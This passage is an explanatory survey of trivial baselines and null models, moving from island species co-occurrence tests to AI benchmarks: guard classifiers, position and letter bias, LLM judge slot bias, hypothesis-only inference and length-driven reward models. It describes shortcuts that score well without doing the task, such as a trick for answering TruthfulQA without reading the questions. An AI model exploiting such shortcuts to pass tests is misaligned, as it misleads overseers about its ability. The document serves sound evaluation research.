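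Against the unconstrained shuffle, the finches have significantly more exclusive pairs than expected, which looks like competition, but a significantly lower C-score, which looks like the reverse. Uneven totals can explain both. Two species that live on one island each will probably never meet, so they add an exclusive pair but only 1 × 1 to the C-score's sum. The unconstrained shuffle spreads the 55 occurrences evenly, about three islands per species, so a pair that never meets adds around 3 × 3. When the shuffle keeps both sets of totals fixed, the number of exclusive pairs is unremarkable (p = 0.24), but the C-score is higher than in almost any shuffled grid (p < 0.001). Gotelli concludes that the finches share islands less than chance would predict but show no tendency to form perfect checkerboards.

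A test that never rejected the null hypothesis would have no false positives, so Gotelli also measured how easily each test missed a real pattern. He started with a grid in which 100 of 190 species pairs formed perfect checkerboards, then swapped randomly chosen cells within each row and ran the tests again after each round. He compares this to a new deck of cards, which is still visibly in order after several swaps but eventually becomes indistinguishable from a shuffled one. A good test should keep detecting the pattern through the early rounds and stop once the grid is effectively random.

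The C-score with both totals fixed came closest to that ideal, with results that remained significant until about half the cells had been rearranged. Counts of exclusive pairs and of species combinations often lost significance almost immediately, since moving a single bird can create or destroy a perfect checkerboard. Gotelli recommended the C-score with both totals fixed for lists of species on islands. He preferred to fix only the species' totals for standardised samples from similar habitat, such as ants from a row of identical traps, because there is no reason to expect one trap to hold more species than another.

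He also took these results as an answer to the charge of circularity, since the test still detected the checkerboards with the totals fixed, but they answer it only in part. He had planted a pattern in how the species were arranged relative to one another. Diamond and Gilpin were worried about birds that competitors had already driven from half their islands. His trial included no such losses, so it could not show whether fixing the totals would hide them.

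### Apples, oranges and plums

Molina and Stone object to the whole procedure. They also criticise its later extension to counts of individual animals, in which Ulrich and Gotelli (2010) paired 14 null models with six statistics to give 84 possible tests.

Part of their complaint is about the term "Type I error". A Type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, and a null model's hypothesis is true only of grids that the model could have generated. A test with a 5% threshold rejects 5% of those by definition. If it rejects 76% of grids made by a different procedure, it has correctly detected the difference. On this view, Gotelli's "error rates" measure power, and by choosing tests with low rates he chose tests that cannot tell two kinds of randomness apart.

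The more serious complaint is that the procedure is circular. Researchers must choose how to generate the artificial grids without interactions, and that method is itself a null model. If they have good reason to think it the best one, they should use it. If they don't, they should test it alongside the others, but it is bound to do well because it generated the test grids. Molina and Stone compare this to judging apples against oranges by using plums as the reference.

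Gotelli's trial is open to this criticism. Three of his four recipes were identical to shuffles he was testing, and three of the four kept each species' exact number of islands. The shuffles in the bottom row of the table also keep those numbers, which gave them an advantage.

The trial still established something, because most ecologists who run these tests want to know whether species settle independently of each other, not whether one particular algorithm produced the grid. A test that rejects a grid of independent species merely because some are rare misleads them, whatever the mistake is called. Molina and Stone allow a similar use of the term in robustness testing, where researchers break one assumption of a null model while the hypothesis of interest stays true. They prefer to break the assumption gradually, for example by letting the row totals vary about as much as sampling errors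 would make them, rather than switch to an unrelated model.

Gotelli's results are good evidence that uneven totals look like interactions under loose null models, but they don't show that the totals are free of competition, and no artificial grid could show that. Molina and Stone advise ecologists to choose the null model from knowledge of the place they are studying. Ecologists would consider whether there is a biological reason why some sites support more species, and whether the row totals reflect how well each species travels or the species are so closely related that competition may have shaped the totals. Only then would they compare statistics by their power. Gotelli had warned in 2000 against looking for one null model to fit every case, and he recommended running several to see which assumption changes the result.

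### When is a hedge an artifact?

An evaluator who chooses a trivial baseline must also decide what to hold fixed. Suppose an honesty test asks a model to pick the more honest of two answers. Guessing gets 50% and the model gets 74%. A rule that picks the answer with more hedging words, such as "probably" and "as far as I know", gets 72%. The model's adjusted score is 0.48 against guessing and 0.07 against the hedging rule.

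If the people who wrote the honest answers hedged merely out of habit, guessing is too weak a baseline and the 0.48 overstates how well the evaluation measures honesty. But admitting uncertainty can be part of honesty. If the writers hedged because they were careful to say what they did not know, the hedging rule already captures some of that honesty, and the 0.07 understates how well the evaluation measures it. The evaluator could plant a known signal in the items and check that the comparison detects it, but someone has to read the answers to find out which kind of hedge the test contains.

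## How far do position and label frequency go on their own?

Some trivial baselines use none of the test items' content. They always output the most common label or pick the same position in a list or document. On some tests, they score nearly as well as systems built for the task, and occasionally better.

### Calling every step unsafe

Guards are models that check each step an AI agent proposes and block the unsafe ones. One test set for guards, AgentHarm-Traj, has 525 unsafe steps and 206 safe ones. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tried a rule that calls every step unsafe. On this set, it had an F1 score of .836 and a balanced accuracy of .500.

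F1 combines recall, the share of unsafe steps that the guard catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. The rule catches every unsafe step, so its recall is 1. Its precision is 525/731, or .718. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × .718 × 1 / (.718 + 1) = .836

Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on unsafe steps and accuracy on safe steps. The rule gets every unsafe step right and every safe step wrong, so it scores (1 + 0) / 2 = .500.

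The two scores differ because F1 ignores safe steps that a guard correctly lets through, so the rule's F1 depends entirely on the mix of labels. On AgentDojo-Traj, a companion set with 352 unsafe steps and 868 safe ones, the same rule would get an F1 of only .448, but its balanced accuracy would still be .500.

Random guessing is too weak a baseline for F1. If a share *b* of the cases is positive and a classifier with no information calls a share *c* of them positive, its expected F1 is 2*bc* / (*b* + *c*), which rises with *c*. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, used this to prove that such a classifier does best by calling everything positive. On AgentHarm-Traj, a coin toss would get about .59, far below the .836 from calling everything positive.

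TS-Guard, a model trained for this task, gets an F1 of .902 on the set, an adjusted score of .40 against the all-unsafe rule. Harmful interactions average 7.29 steps and harmless ones 1.65, so most of the steps come from harmful interactions. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger weighted the 197 interactions equally, TS-Guard's F1 fell to .719. Only 72 of the interactions are harmful, so the all-unsafe rule's F1 also fell, to .535, and TS-Guard's adjusted score stayed at .40. Its balanced accuracy rose slightly, from .754 to .776.

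Other safety datasets have a similar imbalance. The main part of *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can spot agents' own dangerous mistakes, has 400 risky records and 136 safe ones, so labelling every record risky would get an F1 of .855 on the risky records. *HINTBench* avoids this problem by averaging the F1 for risky records with the F1 for safe ones. Labelling everything risky then gets zero on the safe records and .427 overall, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets .803.

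Balanced accuracy can also mislead, because it ignores how rare unsafe steps are in practice. A guard that correctly classifies 90% of safe steps and 90% of unsafe steps has a balanced accuracy of .90, but if one step in a thousand is unsafe, about 99% of its alarms will be false.

### The first three sentences

News summarisation has a position baseline called lead-3, which returns the first three sentences of an article. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) compares its own neural networks with lead-3 on the CNN/Daily Mail collection, where the articles average 39 sentences and the reference summaries fewer than four. The comparison uses ROUGE, a family of metrics that measure overlap with the reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

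| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard neural network | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 |
| See and colleagues' best network | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 |
| Lead-3 | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 |

Their best network outperformed the previous best system that wrote its own sentences but still scored below lead-3. On a version of the data with names replaced by codes, the best system that copied whole sentences beat lead-3 by only 0.4 points on ROUGE-1 and 0.5 on ROUGE-2, and scored 0.2 points lower on ROUGE-L.

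See and colleagues offer two explanations for why copying an article's opening scores well. Reporters put the most important information at the top, and the network did better when given only about the first 20 sentences of an article than when given twice as much. ROUGE also gives low scores to good summaries that use different words from the reference. For an article whose reference reads "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring", the summary "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would score zero. Because there are so many acceptable summaries and only one reference, copying the opening is the safe strategy.

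Later systems beat lead-3 by a growing margin on ROUGE-2, from 1.31 points in *Neural Document Summarization by Jointly Learning to Score and Select Sentences* (2018) to more than four in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020). The 2020 paper also reports a ROUGE-2 score of only 1.60 for lead-3 on XSum, another news collection, compared with 22.06 for a good system. XSum's references are single sentences, so lead-3's success must depend on how the references were produced as well as on the habits of reporters.

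Lead-3 summarizes a news article by copying its first three sentences. These summaries may be good because reporters tend to put the most important information first. Matching Lead-3's score therefore doesn't show that a system can find the important parts of a text whose author did not put them first. Reading tests have the same weakness if most of the answers are in the opening paragraph, and evaluators can check for this by counting how many answers appear there.

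### Skewed keys and biased models

On a multiple-choice test, the position baseline chooses the same letter every time. It does well only if the answer key is skewed. A model may also favor a particular letter, which is a separate problem.

Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions, and the right answer is A on 40 of them. Always choosing A gets 40%. A model that can answer half the questions and picks A for the rest gets 50 + 20 = 70%. It would get 62.5% if it guessed evenly among the letters, or if it still picked A but the key were balanced. A preference for one letter therefore inflates the score only when the key favors that letter.

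Evaluators can find a skewed answer key without running a model, by counting how often each letter is correct. They have to run the model to find out whether it prefers certain letters, reordering the options and checking whether its choice follows the content or the letter.

Unequal accuracy across letters is not enough to show that a model prefers certain letters. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) had models score each option without seeing the others, so option order could not affect the scores. GPT-4.1 mini was still right on only 77.4% of the questions whose answer was D. In 41 questions, the right answer was something like "all of the above", which makes no sense without the other options, and 37 of those answers were at D. Excluding these questions raised accuracy at D to 82.6%.

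Hanna and Feng also showed models the full list of options and rotated it so that every option appeared once under every letter. They counted a question as flipped if the model did not choose the same content each time.

| | Accuracy, MMLU | Flipped, MMLU | Flipped, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 14.2% |
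| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 30.0% |

MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. The models tested are small or older, but even the two stronger ones changed their answers on a fifth of the MMLU sample.

A flip does not always come from a preference for a letter. When Llama reasoned before answering, its flip rate barely changed, but its answers no longer favored one position. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the four positions fell from 5.56 points to 0.81. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found another cause in questions with 20 options. Rearranging only the options that a model had effectively ruled out changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers, even though the plausible options kept their places and letters. Rearranging only the plausible options changed 14.0%.

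Testing only two option orders will miss many unstable questions, those where the model's answer changes with the order. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that two random orders exposed 56% of the unstable questions with five options and 48% of those with twelve, while four orders exposed 92% and 82%. The model's accuracy was 41.6% on unstable questions and 78.6% on the rest, so many of the changed answers probably came from guessing. Testing every order soon becomes impractical, since five options have 120 possible orders. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) instead uses a Latin square, which has as many orders as there are options and puts each option in each position once.

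### Swapping the answers a judge compares

Evaluators often have one language model judge which of two responses is better. Even without an answer key, they can check the judge's consistency by showing it the same pair in the opposite order. If it picks the same slot both times, its two verdicts contradict each other.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,200 pairs of news summaries of nearly equal length. They also varied whether the article came before or after the summaries in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge picked the same slot twice, with a coin toss added for comparison.

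| | Article first: first slot twice | Article first: second slot twice | Summaries first: first slot twice | Summaries first: second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |
| Coin toss | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

With the article first, DeepSeek changed its choice on 53% of pairs when the two summaries were swapped, about as often as random choice would. But random choice would pick the second slot in both orders as often as the first, and DeepSeek almost never picked the second slot both times. Its results look like those of a judge that favours the first summary unless the second is clearly better. When the article came last, DeepSeek favoured the second slot instead. In seven of the eight rows of results, the favoured slot was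 the one next to the article.

This may explain why studies disagree about the same judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the response shown first on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), it preferred the second slot in 273 of the 300 pairs where it chose the same slot twice, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 794 of 795 such pairs. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) leaned towards the first slot on average, choosing it twice on 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot twice on 4.2%. Because the bias differs between studies, an evaluator cannot correct for it using another paper's figure.

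Position sometimes has only a small effect. The judges in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) ranked five responses at a time, and the response in each position came first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, compared with 20% for an even split.

Averaging results over the two orders removes the bias toward one slot, since a judge that always picks the first slot will then give every system 50%. But the average also understates real differences. If a system deserves to win 70% of its comparisons and the judge decides half of them by slot, the system will average 60%.

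Zarei and colleagues also let the judges answer "equal". This option alone made the verdicts less consistent in six of eight settings, partly because judges called a pair equal in one order but not in the other. It worked better when the judges first wrote an analysis of the summaries on separate criteria. Together, the two changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But much of the added consistency came from judges declining to choose. They called most comparisons equal in both orders and named the same winner twice in only 9% to 29% of cases.

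### Whose opinions?

Surveys have no answer key either, so a model's preference for a particular answer letter can be mistaken for an opinion. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues asked language models opinion-poll questions and compared their answers with those of American demographic groups to find out whose views the models reflected.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested this method on 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. They asked 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and recorded the probability each model gave each answer letter. They measured how evenly the answers were spread with normalised entropy, which is 1 for an even split and 0 when one option gets all the probability.

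Americans split almost evenly on the question about their sex, but nearly all answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Each model's entropy, by contrast, was similar on every question, and larger models had higher entropy whatever the question was about.

The cause was mostly a preference for the letter A, which was substantial in every model and so strong in the smallest ones that they rarely chose anything else. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled letters and positions independently to separate their effects, and found that the letter usually mattered more. They suspected that "A" was popular because so many English sentences begin with it. When they relabelled option B as "I", which is an even more common opening, the small models switched to "I".

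They then corrected for order by asking each question with the options in every possible order, or a large sample of orders, and averaging the probabilities for each answer. A model that responds only to letters then ends up with an even split. For example, if a model gives 90% to A whatever A stands for, it will answer "male" 90% of the time when that option comes first and 10% when it comes second, which averages to 50%.

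That is roughly what happened. After the correction, models without instruction training had entropy close to 1 on every question, and the differences between large and small models disappeared. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but only the larger ones moved closer to the census. Even GPT-4, the most human-like model, was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

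An even split distorts comparisons with human groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the distance between a model's answers and a group's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over the options of [model's share × log(model's share / group's share)]

If a model splits 50–50 on a yes-or-no question, its divergence is 0.005 from a group that answers 55–45 and 0.51 from groups that answer 90–10 or 10–90, although those last two groups hold opposite views. The model seems to represent the divided group best, even though its answers express no view.

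The same pattern appeared across the census subgroups, where models seemed most aligned with the groups whose answers were most even. It also held on the opinion polls used by Santurkar and colleagues, and on international surveys with about 2,300 questions. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that models without instruction training were most aligned with people who were lower-income, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic, and represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. Within their categories, the well-represented groups had the most evenly split answers in the poll data and the poorly represented groups had the least. Three large instruction-tuned models were exceptions before the correction.

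These results are strong evidence against inferring a model's political views from the probabilities it gives to answer letters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got very similar results when they tried eight other prompt styles on the models with public weights. The results are weaker evidence that the models had no political opinions, since a model may answer differently in its own words.

Option order still affects newer simulations of survey respondents. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that swapping the order of the options in a question can dramatically change the distribution of answers, and gives a choice between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris as its example.

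*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models predict the spread of human answers, scores each model by its improvement over a uniform guess. That null model is easy to beat when people's answers are lopsided. *Beyond Averages* (2026), a study of simulated shoppers, used a stricter one that predicts the same distribution of answers under every experimental condition. The models had the details of each condition, but none beat this baseline at predicting the distribution of how many items people would buy. The best models beat all the baselines only on choice of brand. Anyone who compared only the average quantities would have concluded that the models answered much as people do.

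## How much of a score survives when part of the input is hidden?

Unlike rules based on position or label frequency, a partial-input baseline uses some of each item's content, but not a part that the task should require. For example, if the task is to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph, a classifier given only the sentence should do no better than always choosing the most common label. If it does better, the sentences alone must carry information about the labels.

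### Building a partial-input baseline

The evaluator first chooses which part of the input to hide and should be able to explain why the task is impossible without it. The evaluator then deletes that part from every item, trains a classifier on the rest using the benchmark's own labels, tests it on new items, and compares its accuracy with the label-frequency rate. Prompting an existing language model with the incomplete items takes less work than training a classifier, but may miss cues that training would find.

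The evaluator has to keep related items together when dividing the data into training and test sets. Two answers to one question often share most of their words. If the true answer is in the training set and the false one is in the test set, a simple word-counting classifier will tend to label the false one true. A more flexible classifier might learn that near-copies have opposite labels and label the false answer correctly. Neither result shows how well the classifier would do on new questions.

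In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) audited 14 benchmarks this way. They split each benchmark into five parts and tested a classifier on each part after training it on the other four, keeping a question's two answers in the same part. They used AUC as their main measure because accuracy was misleading on two benchmarks, where the classifier's high accuracy roughly matched the share of the most common label.

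### A woman selling bamboo sticks

Two papers from 2018 made the method well known by applying it to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Workers paid to help build the SNLI dataset were shown a photo caption, called the premise, and wrote three new sentences, called hypotheses: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely false.

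Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, hid the premises and trained a classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses. It got 67.0% right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts, it got 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for guessing the most common label.

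One SNLI item shows where the cues came from. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

| Label | Hypothesis | The writer's shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| True | "There are at least three people on a loading dock." | Make the details vaguer |
| Possible | "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." | Add a purpose |
| False | "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." | Add a negation |

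Each hypothesis is a reasonable answer to the instructions, but thousands of workers used the same shortcuts, so "at least" came to predict one label and "not" another. The instructions may have encouraged this. In their example, two dogs running through a field became "animals outdoors", and both words came to predict a true hypothesis.

No single word explains the 67%, since even the most revealing words appear in few sentences. Length also helped, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were labeled "possible". Perhaps this is because workers often wrote true sentences by deleting words from the caption and possible ones by adding something.

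DIIN, one of the best systems of the time, got 86.5% on SNLI. Its adjusted score is 0.79 against the most common label but 0.59 against the hypothesis-only classifier. Gururangan and colleagues also split the test set, and DIIN correctly answered 93.4% of the items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% of the others. They warn that deleting the easy items would not remove the artifacts. For example, if a dataset's makers delete every false hypothesis containing "no", the word will start to predict the other two labels.

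Having language models write the items doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI's human-written sentences. The classifiers scored 64% and 72% on other SNLI items, but 82% and 88% on items written by GPT-4. GPT-4's sentences seem to contain the same patterns as the human workers' sentences, but more consistently.

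### Ten datasets

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a neural hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets. The table lists the datasets by size and gives accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Examples (approx.) | Most common label | Hypothesis only | Best published system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 | 89.3 |
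| MultiNLI (development set) | 425,000 | 35.5 | 55.5 | 80.6 |
| SPR | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 | 80.6 |
| FN+ | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 | 80.5 |
| JOCI | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 | – |
| SciTail | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 | 77.3 |
| SICK | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
| MPE | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 56.3 |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 92.2 |
| DPR | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

On six datasets, the classifier beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label, and on SPR it beat the best published system, which could use the premises. Poliak and colleagues found no clear link between the results and how each dataset was made. But the four datasets where the classifier did not improve on that baseline are the four smallest. They may contain no artifacts, or the classifier may have had too few examples to learn them.

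Artifacts can arise even when software generates the hypotheses. For FN+, software generated hypotheses by replacing words in existing sentences, which turned "That is the way the system works" into "That is the way the system creations". A reader can reject the new sentence as ungrammatical without seeing the original.

A hypothesis-only classifier can also succeed by using knowledge of the world. One SPR hypothesis is "The judge was aware of the dismissing", and anyone who knows what judges do would guess that it is true. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such knowledge may be part of understanding language, even if it goes against the spirit of the task, but they are less willing to excuse reliance on statistical quirks of a dataset. Accuracy alone doesn't show which of the two a classifier used.

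### Chest X-ray questions without the X-rays

The image is the obvious part to hide in a test of image understanding. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 of the public questions and answers. On the held-out test, it outscored all the leading models that had the X-rays and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The language model was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have learned the questions before this training.

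The result shows that the wording of ReXVQA's questions and options is enough for a top score, so a top score isn't evidence that a model can read an X-ray. We can learn little about radiologists from this result, because they had not practised on 100,000 questions from the same source.

Asadi and colleagues also gave four leading models the questions from six other benchmarks without the images or videos. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average, but this ratio overstates how much survived because it includes correct answers expected by chance. If a model scores 70% on yes-or-no questions, random guessing would still score 50%, which is 71% of the model's accuracy. On MicroVQA, which has five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them. It kept 71% of its accuracy, but only 57% of its margin over the 20% expected from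 random guessing.

The prompt also affects the result. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on most types of question. Benchmark makers often use such guesses to find questions that don't need the image, so they probably miss some. MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could answer when it was made, yet three newer models got 45% to 50% of its four-option questions right without the images.

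Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks, but the models must have answered many of those correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently on five-option questions, at least one would be right on 49% of them. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, less than the 20% expected from guessing, because the filter had kept only questions it got wrong without them. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

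Images made more difference in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), where a medical language model without image input got 55.3% on 2,548 cases and the best model with images got 68.8%. The text-only model was 4.5 points ahead on one block of questions, with 91.8%, but every finding in that block was present, so always answering "present" would have scored 100%.

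Test makers can also design the items so that no single input is enough to answer them. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026), a model has to decide whether a report is consistent with a set of scores describing the X-ray. Each report and each set of scores appears in both consistent and inconsistent pairs, so a system given only one of them gets exactly 50%. Shortcuts that use both inputs were still possible. A coarse probe, which could detect when a report affirmed no findings while some score was high, got 75.6%. The probe's accuracy fell to 56.3% on a harder subset, where the full system got 98.3%.

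### Predicting preferences from length

Many developers train language models using a reward model, which scores responses. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as preferred, usually by a person. A very simple partial-input baseline uses only the lengths of the two responses.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how often the longer response was the preferred one in three datasets.

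| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Longer response | Reward model | Reward model's adjusted score against length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human judgements | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.13 |
| Stack | Votes on technical answers | 59.6% | 70% | 0.26 |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 80% | 0.46 |

They then trained language models with a reward that depended only on length. Simulated judges preferred these models' responses to the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% of the time on RLCD. Ordinary training did about as well, at 58% and 63%.

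This is weaker evidence than it looks that the reward models had taught little besides length, because the length-only training also penalised the model for straying from its original behaviour. Without that penalty, the win rates fell to 53% and 51%. Choosing the longest of eight responses from the original model gave win rates of only 48% and 52%, although those responses were longer than the ones from length-only training with the penalty. The simulated judges may also have favoured long responses.

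Length predicts choices less well in some other datasets. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model chose among five responses to each of 5,000 prompts and picked the longest 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that length and signs of refusal had little predictive value on their own in an Anthropic dataset of helpful and harmless responses. How well length predicts preferences also depends on the prompt. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), a response one standard deviation longer than its rival won about 60% of the time, but 66% for prompts that scored higher on one of the study's measures. A length-only rule can't adjust for the prompt, so a reward model may outperform it partly by predicting when people want a long answer.

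Length is not always the strongest cue. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied EmoPrefer, in which people chose the more accurate of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in a video. The table compares simple classifiers with trained judges, using an F1 score averaged over the two possible choices.

| Information available | All 1,625 pairs | 310 pairs of similar length |
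|---|---|---|
| Lengths | 56.1 | 40.0 |
| Names of the systems that wrote the descriptions | 65.5 | 63.6 |
| Lengths and names | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Full text | 66.5 | 65.6 |
| Full text, video frames and audio | 66.8 | 65.3 |

Matching the lengths removed the length rule's advantage but barely affected the classifier that used the systems' names. Some systems won 79% of their comparisons and others only 32%. The trained judges did not have the names, but a classifier could identify the system from its writing with 99.5% accuracy.

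The more successful systems may have won because they described emotions more accurately, so these results don't prove that people chose descriptions for their style. But a judge can match the best scores in the table without checking either description against the video, even though the test is supposed to require that check. Yang and colleagues recommend balancing the wins within each pairing of systems, so that knowing which system wrote a description no longer helps.

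### Hiding the prompt

A classifier can also be given both full responses without the prompt. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that in RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, the preferred answers to mathematics questions appear in a box, while the rejected ones follow the heading "# Answer". A classifier can therefore pick the preferred answer by looking for the box, without seeing the question or doing any mathematics.

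RM-Bench, a later test, balances style instead. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that its makers prepared each correct and incorrect response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. They paired each correct version with each incorrect version, giving nine combinations. A rule that picks the more elaborate response is always right in three combinations, always wrong in three, and guesses in the three where the styles match, so it averages 50%.

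In *RMGAP* (2026), the correct response depends on the prompt. Each item has four responses and four prompts, each written to favour a different response. A rule that ignores the prompt picks the same response for all four prompts, so it gets one in four right.

Removing the prompt may make little difference even to a reward model that normally uses it. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had a language model write 16 solutions to each mathematics problem and a reward model pick the best. Across four benchmarks, the chosen solutions averaged 66.5% correct when the reward model had the problem and 66.1% when it did not. Without any selection, the average was 64.4%.

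Xu and colleagues infer that reward models rely more on whether a solution is coherent than on understanding the problem. But all 16 solutions answer the same problem and probably repeat much of it, and a slip in the algebra can be seen without the problem statement. The reward model's scores also changed much more when the researchers altered the problem's numbers than when they deleted the problem, so the model was evidently using the problem when it was there.

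### When the answer alone settles the matter

A partial-input baseline is a fair null model only if the hidden part is needed to judge what the evaluation is meant to measure. Judging whether a response follows instructions requires the prompt, so a classifier without the prompt should do no better than chance. Spelling and clarity can be judged from the response alone, so a high score without the prompt would be no reason to distrust a test of them.

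Tests of harm differ in the same way. If a test measures whether a model can tell dangerous requests from innocent ones, the request is the part to hide. But if it measures whether a response contains working instructions for a poison, the response alone may be enough to decide. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used an automated search to find surface patterns that correlate with the labels in RewardBench 2, another test of reward models. Suppose such a search found a refusal phrase, such as "I can't help with that", in every preferred response of a safety test. The phrase would be an artifact if the test were supposed to measure judgement about requests, but it would be the behaviour being tested if every request were dangerous and the test only measured whether a model declines.

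In an honesty test, the part to hide is the evidence of what the speaker believed. Suppose a model receives a company's sales figures and writes to an investor that sales are rising. A classifier without the figures has no proper way to tell whether the message is honest, so if it succeeds, the honest and dishonest messages must differ in some way besides honesty.

Truthfulness is harder because many answers are true or false whatever the question. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false in any context, and a language model that rejects it without seeing the question has used knowledge that the test is meant to measure. To make a null model, the evaluator therefore has to hide the question and also limit what the classifier can use. Namjoo and colleagues, who mainly examined the TruthfulQA benchmark, allowed only six surface features of each answer, covering negation, hedging, length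 and vocabulary.

This limit makes a high score easier to interpret but also makes artifacts easier to miss. On SNLI, the six features had an AUC of only 0.591, even though Gururangan and colleagues' classifier nearly doubled the label-frequency rate using the words of the hypotheses.

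## What happened when TruthfulQA was tested without its questions?

Namjoo and colleagues used six features to answer TruthfulQA without its questions, the latest of several such attempts. In January 2025 two researchers published a trivial baseline for TruthfulQA, and its creators repaired the benchmark. Other researchers have since found new baselines for the repaired version.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA* to measure how often language models repeat popular falsehoods. A model trained to imitate internet text picks up misconceptions along with facts, and a better imitator may repeat more of them. The benchmark contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest GPT-3 model replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. With its best prompt, that model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while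 a person answered 94% of a sample truthfully.

In the main task, models answered in their own words and people graded the answers. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model that always said "No comment" would have scored perfectly on truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore also graded whether answers were informative.

TruthfulQA also included a multiple-choice version, which originally used the probability a model assigned to each answer separately. Other researchers later began showing models all the options at once, which allowed the models to compare them.

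### Puff the Magic Dragon

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), a post by Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, describes two tricks for answering the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without reading the question. Each question has exactly one correct option, and random guessing scored 22.4% on the 256 questions Turner examined.

The first trick is to discard any answer that implies another. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and the options include smoking weed and smoking marijuana. If either were correct, the other would be too, so both must be wrong.

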